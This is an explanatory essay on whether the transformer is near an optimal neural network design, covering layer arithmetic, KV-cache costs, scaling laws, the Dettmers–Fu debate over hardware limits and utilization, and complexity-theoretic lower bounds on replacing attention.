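# Is the Transformer Near an Optimum, and Can AI Improve Neural Network Architectures?

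## What is a transformer, and what would make it optimal?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in its most common use predicts the next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it at Google for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. It alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Engineers usually count an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as one transformer layer, and they stack dozens of these transformer layers.

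The transformer's basic design has stayed the same for nine years, which raises two questions. Is it already close to the best possible design, or could a different architecture or a better way of learning still save large amounts of computing or data? And can AI find such improvements, either through automated search programs or through language models that propose and run their own experiments? Both answers depend on what "best" means, and defining it requires some arithmetic.

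### One transformer layer, step by step

Each token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers whose length *d* is the width of the model. The original model had a width of 512; large models today have widths of several thousand. The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token it may read, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products to get a score. It divides each score by the square root of the key's length, because very large scores would leave training with almost no signal. It then applies the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's attention output is the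 weighted average of the value vectors.

Attention computes several such averages in parallel, in separate "heads" that each have their own smaller queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of 64 numbers each, because a single average blurs together information from different positions. A fourth matrix combines the heads' outputs into one vector of width *d*. In a language model, each token uses information only from itself and earlier tokens; otherwise the network could look up the answer it has to predict.

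The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. One matrix widens the vector to 4*d* numbers, the network sets the negative ones to zero, and a second matrix brings it back to *d*. Many newer models use a gate instead of setting negatives to zero, which requires a third matrix. The attention layer and the MLP each add their output to their input through a residual connection, which lets the results of early layers pass through to later ones. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

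A trained model generates text one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The chip must reread this cache for every new token. Its size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache of a single 128,000-token text at 41.9 GB for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta.

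Designers have tried to reduce this number. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector and needs 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Llama-3.1 405B, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Qwen3.6-27B keeps full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use a form of linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory. *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B's cache takes 65,536 bytes per token, a quarter of what 64 full-attention layers of the same shape would need.

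### What a layer costs

The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Every entry of a matrix costs two FLOP per token, a multiplication and an addition. For a text of *n* tokens and the two-matrix MLP, one layer then costs:

| Part of the layer | Parameters | FLOP per token | With *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making queries, keys and values; mixing heads | 4*d*² | 8*d*² | 134 million |
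| Scores and weighted average | none | 4*nd* | 268 million |
| MLP | 8*d*² | 16*d*² | 268 million |

The scores and the average are the only steps whose computation per token depends on the length of the text. For each of the *n* tokens, this computation is proportional to *n*, so the total for the text grows with *n*². These two steps take more computation than the MLP once 4*nd* exceeds 16*d*², which happens when *n* exceeds 4*d*, or 16,384 tokens for a width of 4,096. At 1,000 tokens, they take about 6 percent as much computation as the MLP.

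The multiple of *d* depends on what one counts. If the first row of the table also counts as attention, the crossover drops to 2*d*. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written largely at Google DeepMind, compares the scores and the average with all other matrix multiplications in a model with three-matrix MLPs. It puts the crossover at 8*d*, roughly 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts half as much computation for the scores and the average, which is fair if each token attends on average to only half the text, and gets 12*d*. On any of these counts, attention's notorious quadratic term is a minor part of the training computation until texts run to many thousands of tokens.

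Unlike training, generation is limited by memory traffic. The relevant measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves from memory. In training, a chip uses the keys it loads for thousands of queries at once, but in generation it uses them for only one new token. How To Scale Your Model calculates that the intensity of attention then falls to about the number of query heads that share one key-value head. That number is small, and the chips it considers need around 240 operations per byte to use their full arithmetic capacity, so most of that capacity is idle during this step.

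### Compute, loss and compute-equivalent gain

Training runs text forward through the network, which takes two FLOP per parameter per token, and then works backward to compute how each parameter should change, which takes four more. This gives the standard estimate of training compute, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In a mixture of experts, where each token uses only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, N counts only the parameters that a token uses. The estimate leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with text length. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimate with an operation-by-operation count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by at most 10 percent. The paper's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4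 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by this estimate.

What compute buys is a lower loss. The loss L is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers and fitted their losses with a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text isn't fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the scaling exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Researchers still use this form, for instance in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), though the constants change with the data and setup.

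With these numbers, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used a similar amount of compute on 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Gopher's predicted loss is higher because the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

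E is the least certain part of the formula. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) settles on 1.9 for its own data and cites other fits from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of that spread exists because some collections of text are harder to predict than others. But the spread is larger than Chinchilla's two penalties combined, so the formula is better for comparing designs with each other than for estimating how far a good model is from a perfect one.

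The usual measure for such comparisons is compute-equivalent gain, a term from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with the improvement uses compute C, and the old method would need an estimated C′ to do equally well, the gain is C′/C. For example, if a new design reaches some loss with 10²¹ FLOP and the old one needs 3 × 10²¹, the gain is 3. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not improve overall performance as much as five times the compute would.

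The gain can also change with scale, which is why Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute. Suppose two designs have the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the part of the loss above E falls as compute grows, with a scaling exponent of 0.05 for the old design and 0.06 for the new one. The gain is then about 3 at an old-design budget of 10²¹ FLOP, and 10 at 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues report a similar pattern for the move from LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated before 2017, to transformers. An experiment on small models can therefore miss most of the gain a design would give at larger scale.

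### Four meanings of "near an optimum"

People who call the transformer nearly optimal may mean that it runs close to the physical limit of computing hardware. Dettmers (2025) makes a claim of this kind in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Whether it is true depends partly on whether the chip is doing arithmetic or waiting for data, and partly on how much better chips could get. *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, calls an operation compute-bound when its arithmetic takes longer than its data transfer, so that the chip can run at full rate. Large matrix multiplications are easily compute-bound, because doubling the sides of the matrices requires eight times the arithmetic but only four times the data.

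A separate claim is that attention takes the least computation to move information between tokens. "Attention Is All You Need" compared it with a recurrent layer, which carries a summary of fixed size along the text one token at a time. For a text of *n* tokens and a model of width *d*, the computation grows as *n*²*d* for attention and *nd*² for the recurrent layer, so attention needs less when *n* is smaller than *d* and more when it is larger. Attention moves information from any token to any other in one step, while a recurrent layer can take up to *n* steps, and it lets the hardware work on all tokens at once in training. Attention would be optimal in this sense if nothing could provide the same access with less computation.

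A design can also be optimal in loss per unit of compute. It is near this optimum if no other design reaches the same loss with much less training compute, that is, if no available change has a compute-equivalent gain far above 1.

Loss per unit of data is a different target, because it assumes that compute is unlimited and only text is scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory allows an exponent of up to 0.5 for the data penalty under this kind of training, and their fit gave 0.28. Halving the penalty takes about twelve times as much text at 0.28 and four times as much at 0.5. By that measure there is a lot of room for improvement, though the theory doesn't provide a method for reaching the bound.

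A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. Gopher consists of the same kind of large matrix multiplications as Chinchilla and could keep a chip just as busy, but it got a worse loss for its compute. According to the fitted formula, a model ten times larger than Chinchilla would need only about 42 percent as much text to reach the same loss, but more than four times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues also found in experiments that larger models reached a given loss with fewer training tokens.

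Even if models are judged on efficiency alone, their ranking depends on how efficiency is measured. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compared standard transformers with Universal Transformers, which reuse one set of weights at every layer, and with Switch Transformers, a mixture of experts. It found that the order of the models could reverse depending on whether the measure was parameters, FLOP or speed. Reusing weights reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of arithmetic, while a mixture of experts adds parameters that aren't used for most tokens.

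### Architecture, recipe, data and code

Claims of progress often don't distinguish between changes to the architecture, the training recipe, the data and the low-level code. The architecture is which layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. The training recipe covers the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters in response to errors), the learning-rate schedule, the initialization and how compute is split between model size and amount of text. The data covers which text the network trains on and how people filtered or generated it. Low-level code determines how a chip carries out a calculation, without changing what it calculates.

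Chinchilla shows how easily these are confused. Its success over Gopher is credited to a better balance of model size and training text, which is part of the recipe. But Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a newer optimizer, kept a more precise copy of the weights and sampled the training data differently. In a test at 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the extra precision together clearly improved results without any change in that balance.

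The word "algorithmic" has the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues count everything except compute as part of the algorithm. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, uses "software progress" instead, on the grounds that much of the measured improvement probably came from better data. A large figure for algorithmic progress may therefore be very weak evidence that anyone has improved on the transformer's architecture.

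Compute-equivalent gain, counted in FLOP, does not capture speedups from better code. The research group EleutherAI reports that its GPT-NeoX training software ran at 150 trillion FLOP per second on each A100 chip with ordinary attention and at 180 trillion with Flash Attention, which computes the same weighted averages in chunks and never writes the full table of scores to memory. The same network therefore trains a fifth faster, which saves time and money, but the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1 because neither N nor D has changed.

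## Is the transformer close to a physical limit?

Tim Dettmers thinks the transformer is "close to physically optimal". He is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who works on running neural networks with low-precision numbers. The claim is one step in his December 2025 essay, which is mainly about why he expects no artificial general intelligence. He uses it to conclude that even a superintelligence could not improve neural network architectures much.

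### The argument

Dettmers begins by dividing a computer's work into arithmetic and moving numbers to where the arithmetic happens. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic very efficient. They have helped much less with movement, because the numbers still have to cross the chip or come from a separate memory chip. He points out that memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. He writes that engineers could easily build a chip that does ten billion billion operations per second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

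On this view, a good architecture gets a lot out of the data it moves. Dettmers holds that useful processing requires two operations. The MLP computes what follows from the information already in one place. Attention brings in information from farther away, which is necessary because local information alone can only distinguish closely related things. The transformer does both in the simplest way, so a rival can't drop or simplify either operation.

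Dettmers concedes that research might find more effective ways to pool distant information, and he finds some of that work promising, but he expects diminishing returns. State-space models, which like linear attention have a fixed-size memory, look very different from ordinary attention. He considers them another answer to the same problem, so he expects very small gains from them.

### Does the cost of movement grow with the square of distance?

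The premise that moving data takes more energy than arithmetic is well established. *Computing's Energy Problem* (Horowitz, 2014) put the energy of a 32-bit multiplication at about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of a 64-bit read from external memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. Both numbers have fallen since, but reading from external memory still takes far more energy than arithmetic.

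Dettmers also writes that movement "scales quadratically with distance", which is mostly wrong. The delay of a signal on a bare wire grows with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both grow with length and the delay is proportional to their product. But chip designers place amplifiers, called repeaters, at intervals along a long wire. Each stretch then has a fixed delay, so the total delay grows in proportion to length. The energy per signal also grows in proportion to length, because it depends on capacitance, not resistance.

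His only evidence for the square is that larger caches are slower because they extend farther from the processor. That fits a linear relationship just as well. On a flat chip, a memory's capacity grows with the square of the distance it extends, so the distance to a typical cell grows with the square root of the capacity. Horowitz's rough figures for a 64-bit read are 10 picojoules from an 8-kilobyte cache and 100 picojoules from a 1-megabyte cache. The larger cache has 128 times the capacity, so its typical cell should be about 11 times as far away. Reading from it should then take about 11 times the energy if energy grows linearly with distance, or 128 times if it grows with the square. Horowitz's figures differ by a factor of 10, which is close to the linear prediction.

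Dettmers may have been thinking of this relation between distance and capacity, but his argument doesn't depend on the square. It relies on two facts: moving data takes a lot of resources, and it improves more slowly than arithmetic.

### Does the simplest design have to be the best?

The step from "simplest" to "optimal" is much weaker. A claim that a design is optimal covers every possible alternative, so supporting it requires a lower bound, which Dettmers doesn't compute. A lower bound would prove that no design can do the same job with fewer resources.

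Bounds of this kind exist for single operations. *I/O Complexity* (Hong and Kung, 1981) considers the ordinary way of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices on a processor that can hold S numbers at a time. It proves that the processor must move at least a constant times *n*³/√S numbers in and out, no matter how the programmer orders the work. A comparable bound for language models would give the minimum number of bytes that any system must move to predict text with a given loss, but no such bound is known.

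Without a bound, a method's simplicity is poor evidence that it is near an optimum. Long multiplication is the simplest way to multiply two large numbers, and it takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications for numbers of *n* digits. But in 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a more complicated method that takes only about *n* to the power of 1.58.

The transformer's own history has similar cases. DeepSeek-V3's compressed keys and values are more complicated than an ordinary KV cache but take far less memory. A mixture of experts is more complicated than a single MLP but needs less arithmetic for the same number of parameters. If Dettmers counts all of these as transformers, his claim is about a family of designs that differ several-fold in how much data they move, and it can't be true of all of them.

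### How much of a chip does text generation use?

Movement is most expensive for a transformer when it generates text. Engineers estimate the cost with the roofline model, which relates the speed of a calculation to its arithmetic intensity:

operations per second = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then becomes flat. On the slope, memory limits the chip's speed, so faster arithmetic would not help.

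*LatentMoE* (2026) lists NVIDIA's GB200 chip at 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second, a calculation must do at least 1,250 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to use the chip's full computing speed.

Suppose this chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters of 4 bits each, or 35 GB in total. To generate one token for one user, the chip reads every parameter once and does two operations with it, or four operations per byte. The reading takes 4.4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.014 milliseconds, so the chip runs at about 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic speed.

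The usual remedy is batching. If the chip generates a token for each of many users at the same time, it still reads the parameters only once:

| Users in the batch | Operations per byte of parameters | Share of peak arithmetic, parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 128 | 10% |
| 313 | 1,252 | 100% |

The last column leaves out the KV cache. Each user has a separate cache, so a larger batch means more cache to read. Llama-3-70B's cache takes up 41.9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, or 1.34 GB for 4,096 tokens. Reading 1.34 GB takes 0.17 milliseconds per user, while all the arithmetic for that user's next token takes 0.015 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't get above about 9 percent of its peak with texts of 4,096 tokens, or about 1 percent with texts of 128,000 tokens, at any batch size. Storing the cache in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would double both figures.

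The research firm SemiAnalysis found in its benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 that larger batches lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer. Other methods also get more work out of each read. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has a small extra layer that guesses the token after the next one, and the full model then checks the guess in parallel. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 80 to 90 percent of these guesses are right, and the model generates 1.8 times as many tokens per second.

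When a model is too large for one chip, the links between chips can become the bottleneck. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* considers a case where every chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. For all 32 tokens, sending each vector to nine experts and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds over a network link of 50 GB per second. Two such batches alternate, so each of the 61 layers takes 242 microseconds and a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. The theoretical limit for each user is therefore 67 tokens per second, or about 1,200 with the GB200's links of 900 GB per second. Nobody reaches either limit in practice.

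Dettmers is therefore right about what limits these systems. But here faster links raised the limit eighteenfold with no change to the architecture, so it was a limit of one machine and not of physics.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at UC San Diego, answered Dettmers within the month in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu also leads the work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, at the cloud company Together AI. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers use only a small part of the hardware they already have. State-of-the-art training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often reach only about 20 percent utilization, and inference, or running a finished model, is often below 10 percent.

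He uses model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's necessary computation. For training, MFU is 6ND divided by the product of the number of chips, the seconds they ran and the peak rate of each chip. Waiting and communication lower MFU, as does recomputation, where the software discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later.

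His training figure holds up, but utilization depends on whether it is measured against the chips' 8-bit or 16-bit peak rate. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining. By the 6ND estimate, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 340 trillion FLOP per second on each chip. Each chip's peak rate is 989.5 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 trained largely in 8-bit numbers, and its utilization was 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, or 35 percent of the 16-bit peak.

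Newer reports need the same care. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes training DeepSeek-V3's architecture with NVIDIA's software on two generations of chips. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 NVIDIA GB300 chips, which together did 13 billion billion useful operations per second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady running and 18 percent with the slow periods after restarts included. The table puts all these results on the same two scales. It uses a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion operations per second for the GB200 and GB300, and 2,250 trillion for the version of the B300 that Beam's developers used.

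| Training run | Chip | Useful operations per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 architecture, Megatron Core | H100 | 368 trillion | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 architecture, Megatron Core | GB200 | 1,048 trillion | 42% | 21% |
| 2-trillion-parameter model, Fan and colleagues | GB300 | 1,058 trillion | 42% | 21% |
| Beam, steady running | B300 Max-Q | about 470 trillion | 21% | about 10% |

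Some developers do worse. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that utilization is around 11 percent at xAI, which has about 500,000 NVIDIA chips. The utilization figure comes from a person who saw an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the outlet that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40 percent.

Much of the loss comes from splitting a model over thousands of chips. Fan and colleagues describe two ways to do this, each with a drawback. If each chip holds a few layers and passes its results on, chips sit idle at the start and end of every batch. If each chip instead stores a slice of every layer, it must collect a layer's other slices before it can run that layer. Their method fetches the slices early, while the chip is doing other work. On three models, it ran 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as an existing method that slices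 every layer.

Fu has shown that training leaves hardware capacity unused, but the architecture could still be near-optimal. Higher utilization, like Flash Attention, makes training faster without changing the network. MFU can't rank architectures, because it counts whatever arithmetic the chosen network requires as necessary. *InfraRSI* (2026) used automated tuning to raise mean utilization on four training workloads from 17.4 to 30.0 percent. Its highest figures, above 43 percent, were for models that don't use mixtures of experts. Developers still build mixtures of experts because they need less arithmetic per token.

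During inference, by contrast, a chip that generates text at 9 percent of its arithmetic peak may be using all of its memory bandwidth. If so, better kernels for the same calculation can't make it faster. Speeding it up requires shrinking the cache, changing the chip or changing how the model reads earlier text. Fu's single-digit figure is therefore partly evidence of a mismatch between the transformer and its chips, which is harder to reconcile with Dettmers's argument than poor engineering would be.

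### How far are chips from their own limits?

Dettmers's case also depends on chips having little room left to improve. He argues that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most large models, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. After that, in his account, manufacturers added features that each give a one-time gain, such as special units for matrix multiplication, faster memory and number formats of 16, 8 and finally 4 bits. He expects gains from improving whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

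Developers have not yet fully used the last of these features. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that its 4-bit format trains Llama-3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers and gives 3.0 times the peak throughput in inference, though these are a manufacturer's figures for its own product. The details of a format matter a great deal at this precision. In one comparison, a competing 4-bit format needed 36 percent more training tokens to reach the same loss. Dettmers is probably right that this series is nearly over, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Fu answers that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest ones had yet to appear.

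Physics allows far more than this. By Landauer's bound, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A GB200 chip draws about 1,200 watts, so at its peak rate it uses about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 4-bit operation, or 40 million times the bound for one bit. A single operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a hundred, the chip would still use 400,000 times the minimum.

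Ordinary transistors can't get near Landauer's bound, because they must switch quickly and reliably and charge the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates a limit for CMOS, the technology of almost all current chips, by adding up the minimum energy for switching, wiring and leakage. The estimated limit is roughly two hundred times the efficiency of processors at the time. This estimate is rough and doesn't cover the cost of reaching the limit. Dettmers could accept it and still maintain that each further step will require exponentially more resources, but that is an economic forecast and gives no reason to think that today's systems are close to a physical limit.

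The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a sixtieth of what one GB200 draws. Over twenty years, it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which the 12,288 chips of Fan and colleagues would use in less than twenty minutes. This suggests that digital computation is far from the physical limits on energy use, since the brain learns language and much else on very little power. Dettmers disagrees. He takes the brain as an example of a system at its energy limit and writes that digital computation is close to the same limits.

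The source of the brain's advantage is harder to identify. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that matching the brain's abilities would plausibly take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At the brain's 20 watts, that is 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, a range that includes the GB200's 8 × 10¹² in 4-bit numbers. Chips may therefore already be about as efficient as the brain at raw arithmetic. If so, the brain's advantage would lie in needing fewer operations to learn, or in moving less data, since it stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself.

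### The hardware lottery

All of these measurements ran the transformer on chips designed while it was the dominant architecture. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is neural networks, whose main ideas were decades old when researchers found that GPUs, built for video games, could train them quickly.

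The transformer fits GPUs very well, because nearly all of its work in training is large matrix multiplications. Manufacturers have since adapted their chips to the transformer. Dettmers mentions that they have adopted the number formats his research found optimal for language models.

Chips also influence the design of networks. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of NVIDIA's H100 with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. Links inside each machine were still about four times as fast as those between machines. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the designers therefore divided the model's 256 experts into eight groups, put each group on one machine and restricted every token to experts on at most four machines. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Patel argues that DeepSeek shaped its experts for this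 generation of NVIDIA chips, and that Google's TPU chips have trouble running the model as a result. If he is right, someone who compared architectures on TPUs could rank DeepSeek's design lower only because it was made for different chips.

DeepSeek also dropped an idea because it didn't suit current GPUs. Its engineers had developed a number format that stores the logarithm of each value. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. But GPUs are slow at logarithms and exponentials, and converting the numbers could make the communication step take 50 to 100 percent longer. DeepSeek suggested that future chips support such conversions directly.

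The same reasoning applies to Dettmers's physical limit. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), in which he debated Fu, lists the von Neumann bottleneck among his reasons. This bottleneck is the traffic between memory and arithmetic circuits, which computers keep in separate places. Engineers build computers this way, but no law of physics requires it. A chip that stored each parameter next to the circuit that uses it would avoid most of the parameter traffic in the GB200 example, and a different network might suit that chip better than the transformer does. That network would probably lose to the transformer in tests on GPUs. Hooker's argument doesn't show that such a network exists, but it means the transformer's record on GPUs is only weak evidence against one.

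## Does theory rule out a cheaper replacement for attention?

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the time needed to predict text, but computer scientists have proved lower bounds for attention and for some tasks that attention can do. These bounds limit how fast any replacement can be, though they depend on an unproven hypothesis. A simpler argument, which needs no such hypothesis, limits what any layer with a fixed-size memory can do. Transformers also have provable limits, and some layers that need less compute avoid them.

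### The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle has *n* variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", each with at most *k* variables. The task is to find out whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods exist for small *k*, but their advantage shrinks as *k* grows. According to SETH, no method can solve the puzzle for every *k* in 2 to the power of 0.99*n* steps, or with any other exponent that is a fixed percentage below *n*.

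A proof of SETH would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture, so SETH may remain unproven for a long time. Researchers use SETH by showing that a truly subquadratic algorithm for some other problem would solve these puzzles faster than SETH allows. An algorithm is truly subquadratic if its running time grows at most as *n* to the power of 2 − *q*, for some fixed *q* above zero. For example, an algorithm that takes *n* to the power of 1.9 steps qualifies. A lower bound based on SETH still allows any constant-factor saving, such as cutting the number of steps to a hundredth of *n*².

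### Approximating attention

Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, asked when a computer can approximate attention without comparing every query with every key. They considered texts of *n* tokens in which the number of entries in each query and key is proportional to log *n*. If the largest entry grows more slowly than the square root of log *n*, an algorithm can approximate attention with a tiny error in time almost proportional to *n*. If it grows as fast as that square root, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee such a small error, assuming SETH.

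Small entries help because they keep the scores small, and the exponential of a small number is close to a simple polynomial. The simplest such polynomial replaces eˣ with 1 + x. The weighted sum for a query then becomes the sum of all value vectors plus the query multiplied by a sum of key-value products. Neither sum depends on the query, so the computer can calculate both once and reuse them for every query. Alman and Song use polynomials of higher degree, which are more accurate.

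With large entries, the softmax can single out one token among many. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a score about 11.5 above all the others gives one token as much weight as the rest combined. Attention can then find the closest pair between two sets of *n* vectors. If one set supplies the queries and the other the keys, the closest pair gets the highest score. Under SETH, finding even a nearly closest pair takes close to *n*² steps, so attention must take about as long.

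This proof left open whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a rougher approximation. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can't. If all values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. Under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error for all inputs. The proof adds dummy keys that score higher than distant pairs but lower than close ones. The output is then close to 1 if a close pair exists and close to 0 if none does, so even a crude approximation reveals whether there is one. Even after any polynomial amount of work organizing the KV cache in advance, attention for a new token still takes close to *n* steps in the worst case.

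Real models don't seem to fall into the easy case, since *Support Basis* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues) finds that the small-entry assumption rarely holds in practice. Attention can also be computed faster when the query and key vectors are short, but this isn't very useful for large models. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) gives an algorithm that handles entries of any size, with a running time whose exponent depends on the vector length *d*. The time grows roughly as *n* to the power of 1.33 for *d* = 4, but the exponent rises to about 1.97 for *d* = 128, a common length in large models. At a million tokens, that is only about 1.5 times faster than *n*², before any overhead.

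### Tasks that require comparing everything

A replacement for attention could solve the same tasks without approximating it. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) therefore prove bounds for tasks, which apply to any model. They represent each of *n* documents by a list of zeros and ones that records which keywords it contains. One task is to find the two documents with the most similar lists, and another is to find the two with the least similar lists. Under SETH, neither task has a truly subquadratic algorithm.

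Two documents with no keyword in common have a similarity of zero, so finding the least similar pair also reveals whether such a pair exists. Under SETH, answering that question takes close to *n*² steps, so finding the least similar pair does too.

Alman and Yu also show that one attention head, with an MLP before and after it, can answer this question. The head lowers the score between two documents by 3 ln *n* for each keyword they share, where *n* is the number of documents, and the input includes an empty dummy document. With 1,000 documents, one shared keyword reduces a document's weight to a billionth of the dummy's, while a document with no shared keyword has the same weight as the dummy. If there are 30 possible keywords, the head's output is at least 0.001 for some document when some pair has no keywords in common, and at most 0.00003 for every document when no such pair exists.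 The second MLP only has to distinguish these two cases.

The bound applies to total time, so a subquadratic model can't get around it by writing out a long chain of reasoning unless the whole process takes close to *n*² steps. But the bound doesn't apply to hybrid models, which mix full attention with faster layers, because a single full-attention layer already takes quadratic time. A model with full attention in one layer out of four does a quarter of the quadratic work of a model with full attention in every layer, and these theorems give no reason to think it needs more.

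### What a fixed memory can hold

State-space models and linear attention summarize earlier text in a state of fixed size. Suppose such a model has to read a string and then reproduce it. Its output depends only on its parameters and its state after reading, so if two different strings lead to the same state, the model writes the same output for both and gets at least one wrong. A state of *b* bits can take at most 2ᵇ values, so the model can copy at most 2ᵇ different strings. There are Dᴸ strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so the share it can copy is at most 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) use this argument to prove the bound in *Repeat After Me*.

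A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits if all tokens are equally likely. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, enough for 2,050 such tokens. If the string is one token longer, the model can correctly copy at most one in 42,000 possible strings. To recover the missing information, the model would have to read the source again, because any step-by-step reasoning after reading can draw only on the state.

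Ordinary text is easier to store because it is partly predictable. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 equals about 2.8 bits per token. At that rate, a perfect compression scheme could fit about 11,000 tokens into the same 32,000 bits.

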